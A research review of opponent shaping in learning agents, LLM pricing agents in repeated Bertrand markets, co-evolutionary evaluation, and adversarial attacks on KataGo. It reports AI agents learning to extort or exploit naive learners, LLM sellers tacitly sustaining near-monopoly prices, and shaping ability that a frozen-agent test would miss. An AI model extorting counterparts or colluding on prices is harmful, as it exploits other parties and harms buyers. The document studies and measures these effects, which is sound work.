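In the original LOLA experiments, naive learners settled on mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while pairs of LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists LOLA's limits. The agent has to know the counterpart's learning rule, it relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and it looks only one step ahead. When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

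Two later methods, M-FOS (2022) and SHAPER (2024), avoid the derivatives. They treat a whole series of games, with the counterpart learning in between, as one long game. The agent being trained, called the shaper, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward over the series. It can accept a loss in an early game if the counterpart then learns something that benefits the shaper later. M-FOS uses an outer agent to set the policy of an inner agent that plays the games. SHAPER merges the two into one recurrent network that keeps its memory from game to game.

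*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a method that trains a network to produce the updates to the agent's policy, so the learning rule itself is learned. The methods differ in the information about the counterpart they require during play, which determines whether anyone could use them against another company's agent.

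| Method | Information about the counterpart |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule; one variant estimates the policy from observed moves |
| M-FOS | Its policy in simple matrix games, or its rewards in a grid-world game |
| SHAPER | What the shaper's own history contains |
| DUOS | Observed moves |

Lee and colleagues had DUOS play 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, each 20 rounds long, against a naive learner. At first, both cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS had doubled its points per round.

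Lee and colleagues then replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Inducing cooperation therefore required exposing the naive learner to a sequence of changing policies rather than the final policy alone. An evaluator who froze the finished agent and tested it on a fresh learner would have seen mostly defection and missed the agent's ability to exploit learners.

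The same study shows that a shaper's success can depend heavily on having a learner to shape. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against naive learners, kept going straight in the tournament and often crashed into opponents that did not swerve. A naive learner scored higher than M-FOS, SHAPER and DUOS. In the grid-world game, the most complex of the five, DUOS learned what amounts to an ordinary update rule and did no shaping. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limited kind of update they allowed it there.

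### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues applied opponent shaping to language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, replaces SHAPER's recurrent memory with a written summary, given to the shaper, of how often each pair of moves has occurred. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024 with 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each player chose a move by outputting a single token.

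Each training trial consisted of five consecutive 20-round episodes. The opponent, a naive learner that saw only the rules and the last pair of moves, updated its weights after every episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to maximise its total over all five episodes. As a baseline, the experimenters trained two naive learners against each other. After training, each pair played 100 games.

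The competitive games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The cooperative games were the stag hunt, in which two hunters get the most by hunting a stag together but a lone hunter does better hunting a hare, and a modified prisoner's dilemma. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
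|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A lone defector earned 4 points in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper earned almost the maximum. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally let it decline. The result hardly changed when the experimenters started with opponents that cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In Chicken, the baseline average of 2.00 includes runs in which one player or the other always gave way. With a shaper, the opponent always gave way.

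Shaping helped both players most clearly in the stag hunt. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. The modified prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence, because the experimenters raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. This gave the shaper a strong incentive to seek mutual cooperation, and the result shows that it could lead a self-interested learner to cooperate. When the experimenters instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' points, the equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and the opponent defecting.

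The shaper saw more than its opponent did, so the extra information might explain its success. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of moves within each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the scores stayed at the baseline. In Chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 against 1.38, but this advantage came from starting behaviour, not shaping. When the experimenters changed the labels for the other player's moves, which altered how often that player swerved at the start, the better-informed player scored 1.00 against 3.00. A real shaper still earned close to 3 points against an opponent with the new labels.

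This control rules out the count within an episode as the explanation, but it does not separate the shaper's other two advantages. The shaper kept its summary between episodes, and it trained to maximise its total over five episodes. Testing a naive learner that also keeps its summary between episodes, or a shaper that does not, would show which advantage matters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earned 0.10 points a round when constant defection would have earned at least 1, so it had not found a best response to the other player. One possible reason is that it had almost stopped defecting and therefore no longer learned what defection would earn. If so, a learner that explored more would be harder to exploit. The experiments used one small model that could not write messages to its opponent, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are easier or harder to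 shape.

### Learning within a single game

ShapeLLM's opponent updated its weights every 20 rounds. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that in-context learning can also make an agent open to shaping, and that this can lead two learners to cooperate.

In one experiment, small recurrent networks were trained on prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player −1. In half of its training games, each agent played another learning agent. In the rest, it played a simple opponent with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. Agents trained this way came to cooperate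 with each other under both a standard learning algorithm (A2C) and a new one (PPI) that predicts the rest of the game and plans ahead.

They tested each step of their explanation separately. They first trained an agent against the random opponents alone. Because these opponents varied, learning in context was worthwhile. Within a single game, with no change to its weights, the agent worked out how a new opponent behaved and moved to the best response.

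Next they froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the other player just enough that cooperating more is its best response, while keeping the larger share. The frozen agent was vulnerable because it kept adapting toward the best response, which the extortioner controlled. With A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

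In the final experiment, two extortioners trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced the change. With PPI, both ended up cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed, so this last step is less secure than the earlier ones.

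Two controls support the account as a whole. In one, the agents trained only against other learners, without the random opponents, and ended in mutual defection. In the other, they kept the varied opponents, but the experimenters told them at the start of each game whom they faced, and they defected again. Varied training partners are therefore not enough by themselves to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that already knows its opponent has no need to infer anything from the opponent's moves, so the opponent cannot use its moves to influence those inferences. The control without random opponents is harder to interpret for PPI, because the experimenters also had to replace the games on which its predictive model had first trained.

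Training an agent on interaction histories does not always teach it to adapt in context, even when its partner stays the same. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on records of cooking games with 80 different partners, then paired them with new scripted partners. Each partner kept to one policy for 100 episodes, so the agent had plenty of time to learn it.

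The agents hardly improved over those episodes. In familiar kitchens, agents trained with three different methods averaged 7.4 to 8.3 points, and an agent that moved at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens, the random agent averaged 8.0 and the trained ones 2.6 to 6.9. With the least capable partners in one kitchen, agents trained with two of the methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0. Larger networks and longer histories sometimes helped a little but did not change the overall result.

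The training partners may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Weis and colleagues drew random training opponents from the full range of strategies based on the previous round, and tested their agents against fixed opponents from the same family. Jing and colleagues trained their agents with partners that had learned to cook by reinforcement learning, but tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules. An agent may therefore adapt in context to opponents like those it trained with and fail to adapt to others. The kitchen is also harder to interpret because each cook sees only part of it, which may contribute to the difference.

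Jing and colleagues kept the partner fixed to separate an agent's ability to adapt from the effects of a partner adapting to it. The same check is useful before a switching test, because if an agent does not improve with a fixed partner, its recovery time after a switch is weak evidence of how well it adapts.

### Choosing who learns, and how fast

An experimenter who controls both players can freeze either one, restart it or replay a game. This control let Lee and colleagues attribute the naive learner's cooperation to changes in DUOS's policy. It also means that the experimenter's choices partly determine the outcome. In the study by Weis and colleagues, an agent trained against a frozen in-context learner became an extortioner, but two extortioners that could both update their weights moved towards cooperation.

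Experimenters also choose how fast each agent learns. In ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, the opponent updated five times as often as the shaper, with a learning rate ten times as high, so the shaper was nearly fixed while it influenced a fast learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues kept most of the opponent's settings at their defaults, to represent an opponent that the shaper's owner cannot control, but adjusted the shaper's settings for each game. The resulting scores show what a shaper can achieve under favourable conditions, but are a poor guide to how often deployed agents would succeed.

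Nearly all the successful shaping was in games with two players, two possible moves each, and fixed payoffs. An agent training in such a game can experience thousands of its opponent's updates. A business that deals with another company's agent may see only a few updates a year, and may not be able to tell which of its own actions influenced them.

*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* partly separates the benefit of a revision from the effects of changing opponents, for language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions. Its method, OASE, plays the current and revised strategies under identical conditions against saved snapshots of the opponents, and adopts the revision only if it gains more than a set threshold. In two environments, agents using OASE ended closer to equilibrium than agents that revised their strategies by reflecting on past play,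 and they accepted far fewer revisions. Because the saved opponents do not react to the revision, the comparison cannot measure what opponents would learn from it.

An evaluator can cover more of these possibilities by running four versions of the same experiment: both players frozen, only the agent learning, only the counterpart learning, and both learning. If the agent's score falls only when the counterpart learns, the counterpart's adaptation is the cause. If she does not know how fast real counterparts learn, she can repeat the two versions in which the counterpart learns, using several learning speeds, and report the agent's score at each speed.

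## Pricing experiments with sellers that learn

Many businesses let software set their prices, and the profit from any price depends on what rivals charge. Economists often model such markets as repeated Bertrand competition, in which two or more sellers set prices simultaneously in each period and buyers then decide where to buy.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' total profit. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the harshest form of price competition, in which the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. A unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers want 1,000 units per period at any price up to 0.36. Most of the sellers choose from 21 prices, 0.013 apart. If two sellers both charge the monopoly price of 0.36,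 they earn 130 each. If one of them drops to 0.347, it earns 247 and the other earns nothing.

If two sellers both charge k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k. A seller that undercuts the other by one step earns 13(k − 1), which is more than 6.5k whenever k is greater than 2. The competitive prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

Other experiments use goods that differ slightly, so a seller that charges more loses only some of its customers. In the usual version, with two sellers and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

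### Early results with identical sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) paired two copies of a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how much long-run profit to expect from each price, given recent prices. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), each copy learned to answer a price cut with a much deeper one, and the threat of a price war kept prices high.

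Q-learning needs long and costly training, so a real shop is unlikely to use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4 instead. They ran 42 markets of 300 periods each, using two prompts with instructions to maximize long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the prompt that included a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The other prompt, which included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices.

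In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first prompt, replacing the now-obsolete GPT-4 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. Garra used the same market and prompts as the original study, so the choice of model probably explains most of the difference.

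### How long standard learners take to compete

Before testing language models, Bichler and colleagues measured how seven standard learning algorithms price against one another. The algorithms differ in what they learn from:

| Algorithms | What they learn from |
|---|---|
| Exp3, BM-RM and UCB (bandit learners) | The profit from the price they charged |
| PPO (a reinforcement learner) | Total profit over stretches of play |
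| FTRL, regret matching and weighted fictitious play (full-information learners) | The rival's price, from which they calculate what every possible price would have earned |

Each algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself, with ten runs of 10 million periods per pairing. In 25 of the 28 pairings, the market price ended at 0.126 or below. The price stayed near the ceiling, at 0.343, when both sellers used UCB. It ended at 0.219 when PPO played weighted fictitious play and at 0.166 when UCB played PPO.

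Two full-information learners reached competitive prices within the first 10,000 periods. Markets with only one took a median of 50,000 periods, and markets with none took a median of 600,000, with a range of about 100,000 to 10 million. If sellers change their prices once an hour, 600,000 periods is 68 years.

### Why the language model profits

Bichler and colleagues deployed the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two main ways. The point-price agent (P-R-1) sets one price every period. It sees the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and its own notes, and it uses the profit-focused prompt from Fish and colleagues. The distribution agent (D-S-25) assigns a probability to each of the 21 prices once every 25 periods, and a program draws prices from that distribution until the next decision. It sees a summary of how each price has performed but not the rival's prices, and its prompt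 is neutral.

Over 2,000 periods, the distribution agent earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against each of Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB, in ten runs per opponent. It did this mostly by charging less. In the last 200 periods, its price was lower than its rival's 57% to 60% of the time and higher 28% to 38% of the time.

The learners were still exploring, and an exploring rival is easy to undercut. If the rival picks one of the 21 prices at random in every period, the best reply is to charge 0.23, halfway between cost and the ceiling. A seller that does this earns an average of 65 per period while the random rival earns 31, so it gets 68% of the profit without learning anything further. BM-RM came close to being such a random rival in the 2,000-period matches, because the version that Bichler and colleagues chose picked its price at random half the time.

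The language model also needs fewer trials. Bandit algorithms learn about each of the 21 prices separately. But if a seller makes every sale at one price, it would also have made every sale at any lower price, and if it sells nothing, it would have sold nothing at any higher price. Bichler and colleagues wrote a short program that uses the order of the prices. It mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have been profitable and rarely tries higher ones. When they substituted this program for the distribution agent, its final prices differed from the agent's by an average of 0.020, compared with at least 0.033 for the other rules they tried. The agent's advantage therefore doesn't require reasoning about what the rival is thinking.

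It is unclear how long the advantage would last. In the 10-million-period runs, the algorithms explored less and less. In the matches against the language model, Exp3 and BM-RM explored at a constant rate, so they might have remained easy to undercut however long the match went on.

Full-information learners give the language model much less to exploit. After every period, they can calculate what all 21 prices would have earned, so they quickly find the price just below their rival's. Coin betting, one such algorithm, kept its price one or two steps below the point-price agent's and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Against weighted fictitious play, the language model earned 46% of the profit over 100 periods.

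This part of the evidence is thinner. The full-information results come from the point-price agent, mostly in illustrative runs, while the repeated runs that show a large advantage come from the distribution agent. The point-price agent earned 63% of the profit against Exp3, but that was a single run. A real seller may also be unable to use a full-information algorithm, which requires knowing how demand responds to prices the seller did not charge.

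### One seller holds the price up and another undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues also paired the point-price agent with a distribution agent that made a decision in every period. When both agents could see each other's prices, their prices moved to the top of the range after about 45 unstable periods. In the last 100 periods, the point-price agent always charged 0.36. The distribution agent matched that price two thirds of the time, charged 0.347 the rest, and earned 66% of the profit. Buyers paid almost the monopoly price.

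When the distribution agent could not see its rival's prices, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The point-price agent kept returning to a high price and briefly cutting it to win customers back. Prices averaged 0.26, and the distribution agent earned 71% of the profit despite having less information. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one seller anchors the market at a high price and sellers take turns harvesting customers by charging less.

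Point-price agents often wrote in their notes that a price cut could lead the rival to charge less in future. A model's notes may not reflect how it reached a decision, but Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They reset finished runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the market from there. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had originally.

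The seller that undercuts does not always earn the most. Bichler and colleagues paired the point-price agent with a version that differed only in reading a summary of past periods. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent that read the summary earned 86% of the profit. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the two agents split the profit equally when reasoning was off, but the agent without the summary earned 96% at medium reasoning. These were single runs, so chance could account for some of the reversal.

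### Markets with different kinds of seller

Competing firms may buy their software from different suppliers and give it different goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these factors one at a time, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it in the prompt how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

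| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient agents, one with a 32-billion-parameter model and one with a 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |

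Keppo and colleagues conclude that a difference in patience itself disrupts coordination, but their figures don't establish this. A market with one patient and one impatient agent ended almost exactly halfway between the market with two patient agents and the market with two impatient ones. This would also happen if each impatient agent lowered prices by a similar amount and the difference itself had no effect. Their result on data access can't be checked this way because it has no comparison with two poorly informed agents.

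A difference in model size hardly changed the final price, but the agents took longer to reach it. The larger model led in setting the high price and the smaller one followed. Q-learning programs, however, prevented stable high prices within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues say this is because the programs cannot interpret the pricing patterns that the language models use to try to establish cooperation.

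Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested differences between AI suppliers by comparing each mixed market with the average of the corresponding unmixed ones. In each market, four firms competed for 200 periods, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with two firms using each model in the two-model markets. The table gives each model's profit over the last 50 periods, scaled so that 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

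| Model | Only copies | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.95 | – | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.39 | – | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | – | −0.29 |

Average profit was 0.31 in markets that mixed models and 0.40 in unmixed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Profits in mixed markets depended heavily on whether Gemini was present. Gemini always opened at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and its early price cuts stopped at a relatively high level. Gemini and Claude together reached 0.92, above the 0.76 average of their unmixed markets. Claude and DeepSeek together reached only 0.33, below their unmixed average of 0.52. In the market with all four models, the average profit was 0.02,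 compared with 0.40 for the four unmixed markets. This was the only mixing effect that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only on one of the two tests that Lee used.

Gemini kept prices high but earned less than DeepSeek in the markets they shared, where Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. The gap persisted because, after the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee states that the same order held in the market with all four models, but Claude actually earned the most there. Fish and colleagues had found a similar result using only GPT-4. When each seller had a different prompt, the agent whose prompt led to lower prices earned more.

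GPT's average price in its own market was 2.62, so high that many buyers bought nothing. Its negative score there is therefore not a sign of competition. Prices also became stable less often in markets with GPT, in 11 of 100 runs compared with 102 of 120 without it.

### High prices without threats

The Q-learning programs of 2020 kept prices high by punishing price cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that banning such threats would not always protect buyers. In their model, one seller commits to any learning algorithm whose external regret per period shrinks to zero. The second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first one does. If that distribution earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing would, both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly profit.

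The case of the random rival already shows why. A learner that faces random prices does best at 0.23, far above the competitive price, and its rival profits too. The second seller can do better by choosing its probabilities carefully. Let the cost be 0 and the monopoly price 1. Suppose the second seller's price exceeds p with probability v/p, for every p from v up to 1, which leaves a probability v that it charges exactly 1. A learner that charges p sells with probability v/p, so it earns

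p × v/p = v

whatever price it chooses. A tiny change to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, and it settles there. The second seller then makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and earns on average

∫ p · (v/p²) dp = v ln(1/v), with the integral running from v to 1.

This is largest when v is 1/e, or about 0.37, and its value there is also 0.37. The two sellers then earn the same amount, and buyers pay an average of 0.74, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only that prices reach a small constant fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results also suggest at least 0.74.

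The second seller never reacts, so it cannot make threats. The learner has no reason to change its algorithm, because it already earns the most it can against its rival's prices, which would stay the same if it switched. If the learner also has no swap regret, meaning that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, then some fixed price distribution for the second seller makes the pair a Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms.

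When two sellers both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove the same result for two sellers that use common methods such as multiplicative weights, provided the cheaper seller gets every customer. A developer who tested such an algorithm only against a copy of itself would see competitive prices and could miss the high prices that arise when the rival doesn't learn.

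Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Jason Hartline thinks collusion must be "a two-way thing" that a single player can refuse to join. He would allow only pricing algorithms without swap regret. Aaron Roth, who helped prove the theorem, offers no such remedy and points out that using a crude strategy has not historically been illegal.

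A seller that sets its prices at random does not raise prices in every market. When Garra added such a seller to a market of two language models, prices fell below that market's equilibrium level. One likely reason is that the two language models still had to compete with each other, whereas the learner in the theorem has no other rival.

### How the counterpart and the stopping time change the verdict

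In Bichler and colleagues' markets, lower prices leave buyers more of the gains from trade. Buyers kept 95% of those gains when two distribution agents competed, but only 72% to 84% when a distribution agent faced a standard learner. The distribution agent usually charged less than its rival in those mixed markets, which means that much of the difference came from the rival's slow learning. A regulator who looked only at the market price could blame the wrong seller for the higher price.

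The point-price agent's results varied even more with the rival. Two copies of it left buyers with 15%. It also reached the monopoly price with a simple program that raised its price by a step after every sale and lowered it by a step otherwise. The agent matched that program's price from the third period, and both were at the ceiling by the 21st. But against coin betting, prices eventually fell to about 0.19. A test against any one of these rivals would not have predicted the results against the others. DeepSeek's results in Lee's markets show the same problem. A test with four copies would suggest that the model is fairly competitive, but it earned close to the monopoly profit when selling alongside Gemini.

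The length of the test can also reverse a result. In one market of four point-price agents, early attempts to raise prices failed, but from period 74 all four charged the monopoly price. An evaluator who stopped after 70 periods would have recorded competition. Against weighted fictitious play, the language model's share of the profit was 46% over 100 periods but about 35% over the last 40. If total profit was steady, its share over the first 60 periods was about 53%, so a test that stopped then would have shown it ahead. Lee did not stop runs when prices looked stable, because a pilot had shown that some markets change late.

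Results differ on whether adding sellers lowers prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the price was 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. But four Claude firms in Lee's markets earned 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and Bichler and colleagues saw four agents reach the ceiling. The percentages are hard to compare across market sizes. In Lee's market, going from two sellers to four raises the monopoly price from 31% to 54% above the competitive price, which leaves more room for prices to rise.

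The same mixture of models may give different results on different days. Lee collected the runs in two batches, on September 16 and 17, 2026. Markets with two Gemini and two GPT firms averaged 0.05 on the profit scale on the first day and 0.65 on the second. A difference this large in one of 11 combinations could easily be chance, but Lee could not rule out that a supplier had changed its model overnight.

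## Matches between earlier and later generations of agents

Developers replace their agents with new versions, and the counterparts' developers do the same. If each version is tested only against the counterparts in use at the time, scores can stay flat even though every version improves, or rise even though no version improves.

### The Red Queen effect

Suppose an agent's chance of winning equals its own strength divided by the combined strength of the two players.

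| | Agent's strength | Counterpart's strength | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After both improve | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| After the counterpart gets worse | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The agent doubles in strength between the first two rows, but its win rate stays the same. The win rate then rises by 17 points, even though the agent hasn't changed.

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that a species must keep adapting just to maintain its position against competitors that are also adapting. He named this effect after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that when two populations train against each other, a flat score may mean that both have stalled or that both are improving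 equally fast. A rising score may mean only that the other side has declined, which can happen even while it is still learning if training against current opponents erases what it had learned about earlier ones.

### Three generations in a circle

Describing each agent by a single strength assumes that if generation 2 beats generation 1 and generation 3 beats generation 2, then generation 3 also beats generation 1. That can be false. In this invented example, each row gives one generation's win rate against the others:

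| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | – | 30% | 70% |
| Generation 2 | 70% | – | 30% |
| Generation 3 | 30% | 70% | – |

Suppose a developer tests each generation of an agent only against the one before it, and generations 2 and 3 each win 70% of those matches. If generation 1 beats generation 3 in 70% of matches, every generation averages 50% against the other two. A fourth generation identical to generation 1 would also beat generation 3 in 70% of matches, so the developer could report improvements indefinitely by cycling through the same three programs.

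Two populations can cycle through strategies in the same way. Suppose predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators switch to D, which beats C. If B beats D, the prey return to B and the predators then return to A. According to Simione and Nolfi, such cycles were the most common outcome of earlier experiments in which populations evolved against each other.

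### Testing across generations

In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed playing current agents against their opponents' ancestors. The evaluator saves a copy of every generation, or every hundredth, and has the current agent play the saved opponents. In the example above, a match between generations 3 and 1 would reveal the circle. Agents make historical progress if they get better against past opponents.

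Agents that make historical progress may still do badly against opponents that do not exist yet. Nolfi and Floreano therefore introduced the master tournament in 1998. After training ends, every saved generation of agents plays every saved generation of opponents, so an agent from generation 50 also meets opponents from generation 100. Agents make global progress if they get better against both past and future opponents. A master tournament with 15 saved generations on each side has 225 pairings.

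To find out whether the agents improved, the evaluator has to compare generations of the agent against the same fixed opponent. Comparing one agent's scores against several generations of opponents shows how the opponents changed.

Even the future opponents in a master tournament come from the same training run, so they may share habits with the agents being tested. Simione and Nolfi credit Miconi with a stricter test that uses opponents from a separate run.

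Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to play every generation against reference opponents that never change. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes how Noble and Watson did this for poker in 2001, using hand-written strategies. The strategies were far from optimal, but they gave every generation the same test. Unlike a master tournament, this test gives results during training because it doesn't require later generations.

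### Predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi's own experiments are now dated, but they show clearly how these measures differ. The researchers evolved small neural networks that controlled 80 predators and 80 prey, all simulated wheeled robots, for 150,000 generations. A predator scored between 0 and 1, with higher scores for touching its prey sooner. The prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

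The study compared three training methods, with five runs of each. In the plain method, every robot trained against all 80 opponents. In the other two, ten robots trained against ten opponents for 100 generations. The program then tested the old and new robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This removed robots that had learned to beat their ten training opponents but did badly against the rest. One of these two methods, the standard method, also chose training opponents with different weaknesses and gave more credit for success against strong ones.

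With the standard method, predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation. Predators from generation 10,000 scored about 0.10 against the same prey, so the predators had improved. But the later predators scored about 0.60 against prey from generation 10,000, so the prey had improved too. Over the run, the predators' average score against prey of their own generation fell, so that score alone would have suggested that the predators were getting worse.

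By Simione and Nolfi's measure, the standard method produced historical progress until generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey. This measure compares an agent's score against old opponents with its score against current ones, so for predators it mainly shows that the prey kept getting harder to catch. Simione and Nolfi's measure of global progress uses only opponents from generation 150,000, and it shows predators improving until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. Predators from generation 140,000 were not significantly better than those from generation 40,000, although a test based on five runs could easily miss a moderate gain. The plain method produced no historical progress and no lasting global progress.

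### Training against ancestors

Old opponents can be used for training as well as testing. In the 1990s, Rosin and Belew proposed training agents against a "hall of fame", an archive of the champions from every earlier generation. When Nolfi and Floreano tried this with robots, those trained against the whole archive kept improving against the archived opponents but ended up less effective than robots trained without it. One likely reason is that each champion makes up a smaller share of the training opponents as the archive grows. With 100 champions, the newest is only 1% of them.

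*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from an experiment with a language model. The model wrote and revised programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat the champions of all earlier rounds. The experimenters then tested the champions against human-written programs not used in training.

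Programs evolved for a single round, against one opponent, together defeated or tied with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them defeated only about 28%. Individual programs evolved over more rounds did better against the human-written ones. Success against ancestors alone would have shown only that the programs had improved on earlier generations, while the tests against outside opponents showed that they had become more general.

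### An arms race in Go

Researchers have documented an unusually long arms race in the board game Go, mostly between 2022 and 2024. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly through self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

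The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. But human amateurs beat the adversary, so amateurs, the adversary and KataGo form a cycle like the three generations above, in which each beats one of the others and loses to the third.

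In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games to start from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but retrained versions won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the series.

| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
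|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Another retrained version | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried to train KataGo against new attacks until none were left. In each of nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They played every adversary against every version of KataGo, which amounts to a master tournament. With at least 16 search steps per move, each KataGo version usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. Each adversary usually beat the version it had trained against and all earlier ones.

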